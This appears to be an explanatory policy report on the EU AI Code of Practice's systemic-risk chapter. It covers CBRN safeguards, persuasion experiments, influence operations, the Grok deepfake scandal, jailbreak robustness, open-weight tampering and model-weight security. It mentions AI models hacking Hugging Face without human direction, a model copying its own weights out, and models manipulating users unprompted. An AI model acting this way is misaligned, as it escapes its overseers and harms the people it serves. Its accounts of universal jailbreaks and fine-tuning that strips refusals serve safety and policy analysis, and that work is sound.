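In recital (g) of the Code's safety chapter, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". Several companies had already taken such precautions before the Code took effect. Anthropic activated its "ASL-3" protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background develop CBRN weapons. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT Agent that July, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Google added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model reached an early-warning level for CBRN risks.

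These decisions can be reasonable even though, in a trial, novices with models did no better than those without. The companies made the decisions before the results were known, and the trial couldn't have ruled out that models doubled the success rate. Leaving out a needed safeguard could also contribute to an epidemic, which would be worse than hindering researchers with an unnecessary one.

For known weapons, Anthropic has since moved from taking precautions to treating its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities. The main uncertainty is now about novel weapons, which CB-2 covers. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty"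 and kept the biological safeguards on the public version.

Recital (f) of the Code encourages providers to reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the filters had stopped too much harmless work. The model continued to block requests in areas such as virology and toxicology, which are useful for both medicine and weapons. Biomedical organisations that need more access can apply for the less restricted version of the newest model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). These organisations also have the skills and laboratories to misuse it, so Anthropic has to be confident about their motives.

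## How are disinformation and other abusive content treated?

One of the Code's four specified risks is "harmful manipulation", which covers some disinformation campaigns but leaves out a lot of false content. Disinformation is not listed as a risk of its own. Sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material appear only as examples for a provider to consider. When people used the chatbot Grok to make such images in the winter of 2025–26, the EU first turned to the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms.

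### What counts as harmful manipulation

Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must target large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. They pay particular attention to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect.

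True content can be manipulative in this sense, and not all false content is. Suppose a website owner uses a model to write a million invented stories about celebrities to earn advertising money, and doesn't care what readers believe. This is hardly a strategic distortion of beliefs. A mass of false posts would count if somebody used them to change what many people think or do, and the model made the persuasion, deception or targeting significantly more effective. The case is weaker if the model only makes the posts cheaper to write.

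Recital 110 is broader than the Code's final definition of manipulation because it refers to disinformation and to the spread of false content in general. The European Commission's second draft of the Code was closer to the recital. It included "large-scale election interference" and coordinated campaigns that distort public discourse, whereas the final definition mentions only that manipulative capabilities could undermine democratic processes. Election interference can still qualify if it works through manipulation. Appendix 1.1 also lists false content and risks to democratic processes as examples, so a provider has to consider them even where the definition of manipulation doesn't apply.

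The final definition is broader than the second draft's in one way, since a single important target is enough, even without a large audience. In June 2025, for example, somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers.

Unlike the definitions of CBRN risk and cyber offence, this one doesn't mention malicious actors. It could therefore cover a lawful political party that uses a model to deceive voters, or a model that manipulates its users without anyone asking it to. A provider whose scenarios included only hostile states and criminals would miss both cases.

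### How persuasive are models in experiments?

The largest set of experiments, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025, involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. In the most persuasive setup, opinions moved by 15.9 points on average compared with a control group, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

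Conversations worked 41 to 52% better than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Personalisation added less than one point on average, though it is often what people fear most. Additional training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Both worked largely by making the model produce more factual claims, and the most persuasive setups also produced more false ones. In the setup that shifted people's views by 15.9 points, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

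With additional training, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o. This makes it harder to argue that the risk is specific to the most advanced models. But when models received the same additional training, larger ones were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computation.

The same month, *Nature* published experiments on real elections by a second team, led by Hause Lin. Models talked with 2,306 people in the United States, 1,530 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, arguing for one of the main candidates. In the US experiment, the model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while the model supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The effect shrank considerably when the researchers stopped the model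 from using facts and evidence.

The effect may have been smaller in the United States because people had already firmly made up their minds about two very familiar candidates. Both teams tested models that companies have since replaced with much more capable ones, so current models could be more persuasive.

### Why might a persuasive model change few votes?

The researchers paid the participants, who knew they had to talk to a model. Someone running an influence campaign first has to get people's attention, so a large effect per conversation can become a small effect on an election. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an operator messages a million voters and 1% reply and have a full conversation with the model. If one in ten of those 10,000 people decides to change their vote, and 40% of those who do still hold the new view on election day, the operator gains 400 votes.

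A shift of a few points on an opinion scale also doesn't necessarily change a vote. A voter whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 will probably still vote for somebody else.

In a 2025 analysis based on experiments with 10,417 participants, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. But they found that traditional methods were much easier to scale. Getting millions of people to talk to a campaign's chatbot is harder than showing them a television advertisement.

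Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted over 1,700 AI-written comments in the Reddit forum Change My View. According to their preliminary results, the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. The researchers decided not to publish after users protested at the lack of consent. The result suggests that AI arguments can persuade people in ordinary online discussions outside the laboratory, but this forum is for people who invite others to challenge their views.

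### What influence operations have achieved

The operations that AI companies have caught mostly reached small audiences. In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert campaigns that had used its models, from Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. It rated none above the second level of a six-level scale of how far an operation spreads. In June 2025, it described a probably Russian campaign about that year's German election, which used ChatGPT to write German posts for a Telegram channel with 1,755 subscribers and an X account with about 27,000 followers.

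Anthropic reported a more sophisticated case in April 2025. A company that sold influence campaigns to clients in several countries used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should like, share or reply to a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

Companies may be better at catching clumsy campaigns, so these cases don't show that every AI-assisted campaign fails. Audience size is also weak evidence of whether anyone changed their mind. Still, the contrast with the experiments is large enough to suggest that these campaigns don't usually lack persuasive writing.

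Other campaigns show how operators can reach a large audience. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, after intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign involving about 25,000 TikTok accounts and paid influencers. Such a campaign doesn't need an advanced language model. Operators can also reach people through advertising. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI to impersonate public figures who had supposedly profited from an investment. These advertisers wanted money, but a political operator could buy attention in the same way.

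Operators can also try to reach people through chatbots that are already popular. A pro-Russian network called Pravda publishes millions of articles on websites with few human readers, possibly so that chatbots will repeat them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of its tests. Another team found a rate of only 5% in tests it published that August, and thought the problem arose mainly on topics with few reliable sources. Banning accounts would not stop this kind of misuse, because the network doesn't need an account with the model's provider.

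Someone inside an AI company could reach a chatbot's users more directly, by changing the chatbot's instructions. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI, Grok's developer, blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed quickly because the replies were out of place, but a subtler change might have lasted longer.

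### Number, capacity and motivation in influence operations

States and companies that work for paying clients run most of these campaigns. There are far fewer of them than cybercriminals, and they have money, staff and clear goals. They could produce plenty of text before language models existed. Russia's Internet Research Agency, for example, employed hundreds of people to write posts and comments around the 2016 US election.

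A model therefore greatly increases the number of attempts in the formula for added harm, but may barely increase the number of people each attempt reaches. A provider that measures only how many posts its model can write will probably overestimate the risk. It should also look for ways the model increases the audience, such as running accounts that platforms can't distinguish from real people's or holding thousands of private conversations at once.

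Commercial operators and states have different motives, but a lack of influence may not discourage either. A company that sells 10,000 comments gets paid whether or not anyone finds them convincing, and a state may continue after repeated failures because each attempt is cheap. Cheaper tools could also attract new operators, such as local politicians or small businesses that couldn't previously afford a campaign. Past operations provide little evidence of how many there would be.

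When the target is a minister or a central banker, the number of operators and the size of the audience matter much less. One skilled team that knows the target well could do great harm with a single conversation.

### Can a provider assess manipulation by testing a model?

Hugging Face objected that persuasion depends too much on context for anyone to evaluate or mitigate it at the model level. The 2025 experiments weaken the objection to evaluation. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 19 models under similar conditions and found clear differences, so a provider can test whether its new model is more persuasive than its last one, or than a message written by a person. Testers would also have to try additional training and persuasive instructions, because these changed the results so much.

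A provider can't use such a test to predict how many people a campaign will reach or how they will vote. Even the effect of one conversation depends on the setting, as the difference between the American and Polish results shows. The provider therefore needs to estimate reach separately, using evidence from platforms and past campaigns.

The objection is stronger for mitigation. A request for 50 comments about a tax, each in a different voice, could come from someone running a network of fake accounts, a novelist or a teacher preparing a lesson. The provider can look for suspicious patterns across many requests and accounts, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but it usually can't see where the comments appear or who reads them. The Code's second draft acknowledged that providers might be able to assess a few risks but not mitigate them.

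OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and its public framework has no manipulation tiers. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google's approach fits the Code better. A provider could define one measurable tier as models that persuade people much more than a professional campaign message does. It could then use its separate estimate of reach to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

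### Why sexual deepfakes may not be a systemic risk

Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images are among the examples in Appendix 1.1, so a signatory must consider whether they pose a systemic risk. The signatory could reasonably conclude that they don't, because small, older image generators can produce such images, which makes it hard to call the harm specific to the most advanced capabilities. This argument is weaker when a provider connects an image generator to a widely used chatbot. Such a product could meet the definition's requirements on reach and harm to fundamental rights, but the provider could still argue that the capability is old.

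The three factors are very different here from those for influence operations. There are many potential misusers, and they need almost no skill. They may want sexual gratification, revenge or money, or just to humiliate somebody. They don't need a large audience, because a single image sent to a victim's classmates can do serious harm.

For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or roughly one in six women members. The 50 include many members for whom the search found no fake image. Eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images online at the time, and 22 appeared on pages that combined their biography or portrait with links to tools for making such images. In other cases, a search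 result remained but the content might have disappeared or never existed. A web search also can't find images shared in private groups, so the true number of victims could be higher than eight.

### What happened with Grok

From late 2025, X users could send Grok a short written request to alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that ordinary photos posted online were enough. Users needed no technical skill or second account because Grok was built into the platform, where it replied publicly.

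*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok users generated and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this figure from a sample of 20,000 images. It counted sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, so some may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Even a much lower number would be far too high to blame on a few unusually determined users.

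xAI restricted image editing in January 2026, but Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician were still accessible on Grok's own website in June. Guides to getting round the restrictions were also publicly available.

The dispute over who is responsible has reached the courts. In July, xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that xAI was itself facing lawsuits that argued the company was responsible. Suing individual users might deter a few, but it wouldn't work well as the main defence against thousands.

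### Which law the EU applied

The Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the DSA in January 2026. It was still pending in early December. (The €120 million fine that X received in late 2025 concerned other breaches of the DSA, and Lecourrier.vn's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's remedies for those in July.)

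The Commission had practical reasons to use the DSA. It could already enforce that law, and the images were spreading on a very large platform. The Commission couldn't yet enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and the Act didn't specifically ban systems that make such images.

The legislators then added one. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the ban wasn't in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament both introduced versions of it in March 2026, after the Grok scandal. The final text, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), covers two kinds of AI system:

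- systems whose intended purpose is to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent;
- systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material without significant technical modification, and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

The second kind matters most for a general-purpose chatbot. A provider must account for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and correct misuse that it observes or others report. It can't avoid the ban simply by forbidding such images in its terms of service.

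The ban wouldn't have covered everything people did with Grok. For adults, it applies only to images that reveal intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. Many Grok users asked for women in bikinis or underwear, and the regulation's recitals exclude partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts. The separate ban on using a system to make prohibited images applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use AI for personal purposes. It therefore probably doesn't cover a man who makes a fake nude of his neighbour at home, and member states have to deal with such cases under criminal law.

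The EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026. The next day, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular websites for making fake nudes were still accessible in the EU. This is weak evidence about whether the ban will work in the long run, but The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had already warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it.

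### How the AI Act and the Digital Services Act divide the work

Broadly, the AI Act covers what models and AI products can produce, and the DSA covers how platforms spread it. Suppose someone makes a fake video of a candidate admitting to a crime and posts it a week before an election. Several parties may have duties:

| Party | Law | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | AI Act, Article 55 | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the model, which may include its help with such campaigns |
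| Provider of the video generator | AI Act, Article 50 | Add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content |
| Very large online platform | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce the risks of its service, including its recommendations and advertising |
| Person who made the video | Mainly national law | Comply with laws on elections, defamation and fraud |

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), deepfakes must also carry a label identifying them as such. The marks and labels could help a platform find the video, but someone determined to misuse a tool will try to remove them or choose a tool that doesn't add them.

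The platform's duties are especially important for influence operations because these operations usually lack reach, which the platform controls. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that in November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of its feed repeatedly recommending similar harmful videos. The Commission was concerned with how the videos reached people, regardless of who made them. It could also ask whether a platform had properly assessed the risk of its feed promoting a disinformation campaign.

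The division is less clear when a chatbot is part of a platform, as Grok is. Recital 118 of the AI Act says models embedded in very large platforms are subject to the DSA's risk management rules, and companies are presumed to meet the Act's corresponding duties unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. The 2026 regulation likewise makes the platform's DSA risk assessment the "first point of entry" for assessing embedded AI systems, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

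This arrangement works only if the platform includes the chatbot in its assessment. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok, either as part of its service or as a related system. A Commission decision agreeing with this would help close the gap for other platforms with built-in chatbots.

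The DSA's strictest duties don't cover small websites, because they apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm from sexual deepfakes occurs on small sites, often outside the EU. The Commission is therefore also putting pressure on the services that lead people to them. According to the Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, when the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of apps that make fake nudes.

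The DSA is harder to apply to private conversations with a chatbot, because there may be no public post for a platform to find, label or stop recommending. The experiments suggest that conversation is also the most persuasive way to use a model. The model's provider may be the only company able to notice this kind of manipulation. If the misuser runs an open-weight model, it may go unnoticed.

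## Which safeguards against misuse are adequate, and what about open-weight models?

A provider that finds a risk unacceptable has to restrict the model or add safeguards before going ahead. Commitment 5 of the Code covers safeguards that limit what people can do with the model, and Commitment 6 covers protection against theft. Many of these safeguards depend on the provider running the model on its own servers, so publishing the weights permanently removes them.

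### How robust is "sufficiently robust"?

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the provider releases the model. Adversarial pressure means deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give the examples of jailbreaking, where a user gets the model to give help that its safeguards should block, and fine-tuning attacks, where somebody retrains the model to remove its restrictions.

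The measure doesn't specify how long a safeguard must hold out, or against whom, so it makes sense to apply it by going back to the risk scenarios. A safeguard that takes an expert a day to defeat may be enough against a lone novice, but not against a state-backed team. A safeguard is sufficient if the risk from the people who can still defeat it is acceptable.

Appendix 3.3 supports this reading. The more a provider's decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider has to test it, including under attack. The provider must also consider how likely the safeguard is to become less effective. This matters because if one expert posts a jailbreak online, thousands of novices can use it until the provider fixes it. A provider should therefore measure how quickly it notices and fixes jailbreaks, as well as how hard they are to find.

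### Which misusers does each safeguard stop?

The Code lists eight examples of safeguards but doesn't require any particular one. Five kinds are the most relevant to misuse. The last two columns give an assessment that isn't part of the Code.

| Safeguard | How it works | Whom it mainly stops | Who may get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The provider removes dangerous material, so the model doesn't learn it | People who can't find the material or retrain a model | People who can do either |
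| Trained refusals | The model learns to decline harmful requests | Casual or impulsive misusers | Anyone with a working jailbreak |
| Monitoring | Separate programs check requests and answers | Novices, and experts with little time | Skilled, persistent attackers and people whose requests look harmless |
| Checks on customers | The provider verifies who they are and bans misusers | People who fear identification | Users of stolen or resold accounts |
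| Vetted access | Only approved customers get the most dangerous capabilities | Most people without a suitable employer | Insiders and people who steal an approved account |

Developers increasingly combine several of these safeguards, an approach called "defence in depth", according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). In GPT-5.6, according to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust, one program monitors the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a second check decides whether to block it. Another program flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a separate model then judges whether the response breaks the rules. OpenAI also reserves the most sensitive capabilities in both fields for trusted defenders.

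The benefit of using several layers of safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one request in a thousand gets through all three. If the same trick defeats every layer, one in ten still gets through. A provider therefore needs to test the layers together as well as one at a time.

### How long do safeguards hold out?

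By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had defeated the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes "universal" jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests. A model jailbroken this way answered almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

The effort needed to bypass safeguards varied widely between models. For one model, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked help with biological misuse. For another, released six months later, getting such help took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. Safeguards were usually much weaker outside biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that bypassing them took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

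Cyber safeguards have since become harder to defeat, at least at some companies. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, possibly in the same test. OpenAI then used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips (about 80 years on a single chip) to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" still.

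These hours are hard to translate into risk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. It has also had help that criminals don't get, since OpenAI once gave it safeguard prototypes and let it switch some off to test the others. But even attackers in the lowest class on RAND's scale have several days. Automation may also reduce the need for experts. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

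The International AI Safety Report found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, that implies a success rate of about 7% per attempt, and someone who can try 50 times has a 97% chance of getting through at least once. Bans are therefore more useful than they look, because they limit the number of attempts, provided that the misuser can't simply open another account.

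AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. Robustness depended mainly on how much work the company had put into its defences. A provider therefore can't assume that its next model will be harder to misuse just because it is more capable, and it can infer little about its own models from a rival's good results.

### What do safeguards cost legitimate users?

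A filter that checks only the question cannot distinguish between legitimate and malicious users who ask the same thing. A virologist studying how a virus spreads may ask the same question as a terrorist who wants to spread it, and a security researcher hired to test a bank's defences may ask the same question as a criminal hacker.

Because misuse is rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless requests. Suppose biologists send a million harmless requests and misusers send 100 harmful ones. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones will block 95 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones. These figures are invented, but Anthropic's decision to block about 85% fewer biology requests suggests that the problem is large in practice.

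Some of those users will switch to an open-weight model that doesn't refuse, so the provider loses their business without making anybody safer. Others, such as a doctor who needs a quick answer about a toxin, may not get one.

Better safeguards can reduce the burden on legitimate users. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. It also trained Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so that other users don't face the same restrictions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test that uses harmless, high-risk and dual-use questions to check for both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. The best models correctly refuse over 90% of the high-risk questions. The dual-use questions are harder to score because the right response depends on who is asking.

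Vetted access solves part of this problem by letting a provider check the user instead of the question. It works well for a hospital or a large security firm. But students, independent security researchers and small laboratories in poorer countries may struggle to prove that they are trustworthy, even though their work may be equally valuable.

The Code gives providers some reason to care about these users. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for the purpose, and a filter that blocks far more than it needs to is hard to call necessary. But Measure 5.1 does not require providers to measure how many legitimate requests they refuse, so the AI Office may receive detailed evidence about harmful requests that get through and very little about legitimate requests that are blocked.

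### Protecting the model from thieves

Commitment 6 requires enough security to keep the risks from theft, leaks and unauthorised access at an acceptable level, because a thief could run a stolen model without the provider's safeguards.

The thieves a provider names under Measure 6.1 must include insiders as well as the team of ten professional hackers the Code describes. The Code defines insiders broadly, covering disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get themselves hired, and an AI model that copies its own weights out of the company.

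The Code doesn't mention states by name, but the provider must also include in its security goal any "other expected threat actors", taking into account what its models can do. A company whose model can break into hardened networks should expect foreign intelligence services to want it, so a goal that covered only criminals would be difficult to justify.

Appendix 4 lists the measures, which a provider may replace with others that achieve the same objectives. They include:

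- a register of every device and location that holds a copy of the weights;
- encryption of the weights in storage and in transit;
- background checks on staff who could read or change them;
- a check at least every six months of which people and programs have access;
- limits on how much data can leave through an interface.

Limiting how much data can leave through an interface works against theft of a model's weights because weights are very large files. If a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and the interface lets out one gigabyte a day, a thief would need almost three years to copy it through the interface.

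A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. The exemption covers more models as open-weight models improve, so a company could lawfully relax its security for a model it had to guard closely a year earlier.

The wording is ambiguous, because "capabilities" could mean overall ability or each dangerous ability separately. Suppose an open model is better than a closed one at nearly everything, but its developer removed virology from its training data. The closed model would still be worth stealing if it could help with virology. Under the Code, signatories should interpret its measures in light of their purpose, so a provider should claim the exemption only if the open model is also at least as capable in the areas where misuse would be most harmful.

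### What changes when anyone can download the model?

The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or ban its users, and it can't fix weaknesses in copies they have already downloaded. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can cheaply reverse that training. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. They also note that developers often report that such defences resist thousands of steps of retraining, while independent testers have found that the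 best ones withstand only several hundred.

Recent open models have barely hindered testers. In July 2026, a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed, but criminals are unlikely to obey a licence even if it forbids misuse.

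### Can a developer build safeguards into the weights?

The most promising approach is to stop a model from learning dangerous information. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models knew much less than unfiltered models about the removed topics and did as well on unrelated ones. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics, over ten times more than models with safeguards added after training.

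Filtering doesn't help if somebody supplies the missing information, because the models could still use dangerous material that appeared in a prompt or search result. A filtered model is therefore less useful for teaching a novice, but it may still help somebody who already has the right papers.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that retraining a model to undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would now cost less than $100. They also tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Restoring the lost ability in the largest model cost at most about $80 in computing time.

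Cost will therefore stop very few attackers. They still need suitable data and enough skill to retrain a model, though AI agents that write software may now supply some of the skill they lack. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters misusers but does not block them.

In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi reported in *DETER* a way to make it harder to restore removed knowledge by retraining a model. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out the documents with the most medical content, then periodically used some of them to make the model worse at predicting medical text. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed 20 times as much retraining to recover its medical knowledge as one trained only on filtered data. The factor was only three for their smallest model, which suggests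 that the method may work better on larger models.

Even a twentyfold increase in the text needed for recovery can leave the total small. The billion-parameter model recovered after training on about 2 million tokens of medical text, roughly 0.01% of the amount used to train it originally. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model hundreds of times larger, or on real weapons knowledge.

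*Deep Ignorance* and *DETER* both deal with a model's knowledge, an approach that suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can remove papers about dangerous viruses from the training data and keep most of biology. But the ability to break into a network probably comes from general programming skill, and filtering out that skill would ruin the product.

A different technique could make vetted access more secure. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to concentrate chosen knowledge in one part of a model, so that the developer can delete that part after training. A single training run then produces a complete version for trusted users and a safer one for everyone else. So far, the evidence comes from small models and from stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as Spanish.

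Specialised biology models are a weak point. Epoch AI found safeguards against biological misuse in 95% of the leading language models it examined, but in only 1.4% of other biological AI models. Most of those other models probably aren't general-purpose, so the Act's rules on systemic risk wouldn't apply to them.

### How far behind are open models?

Open models matter less for systemic risk if they are far behind the best closed ones, because defenders then have time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this time an "adaptation buffer". During most of 2025, open models trailed by six to ten months on AISI's cyber tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026.

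AISI warned that this result didn't show whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Kimi K3 didn't quite match it that month, completing an average of 17 of 32 steps on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. By November, its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Mythos 5, which was then five months old.

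A gap of a few months matters more when progress is fast. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model five months behind can complete tasks only about half as long. Defenders, however, need time to install updates and replace old equipment, and faster AI progress doesn't shorten that time.

Open models can also be much cheaper. One attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was considerably less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

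### Should the most capable models be open?

One argument for open-weight models is that they give users more control. An organisation that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send confidential data to a provider, and nobody else can alter or withdraw the model. European users have reason to value this after the US government temporarily cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026. Open models also put pressure on prices and give small companies a base for their own products. Researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own.

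Open-weight models also benefit defenders. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that OpenAI models had tried to hack into Hugging Face without human direction, and that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend them off. A defender analysing malicious code quickly needs a model that won't refuse because the code looks dangerous.

The case for limiting open-weight release is that it is permanent. A company that discovers its hosted model can help people make a weapon can block those requests the same day, but if it has published the weights, it can only warn people. In cybersecurity, defenders may gain as much as attackers from an open model because they can use it to repair software. That argument is much weaker for pathogens, because producing and distributing a vaccine takes time even with a better model.

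Both sides have a point, and their disagreement is narrower than it may seem. Most existing open models add little risk, because people can already download something similar. The difficult case is the first open model with a dangerous new capability. Delaying the release of its weights could preserve many of the benefits of openness. Measure 5.1 gives the example of not publishing the weights "initially". This would let the provider watch for misuse on its own servers and give defenders several months to prepare. The delay would achieve less if a competitor released an equally capable model in the meantime.

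### What must an open-weight provider do?

The AI Act exempts many free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but under Article 53(2) this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Article 55 also makes no exception for open models. Recital 112 adds that the AI Office particularly needs to know about models with systemic risk before an open release, because compliance measures may be harder to apply afterwards.

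The Code sets the same standard for open and closed models. Measure 4.2 allows a provider to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Open-weight providers have fewer safeguards available, but that doesn't make a given risk any more acceptable. The Code's instruction to take the release strategy into account could be read as more lenient towards them, but that reading fits the rest of the Code less well.

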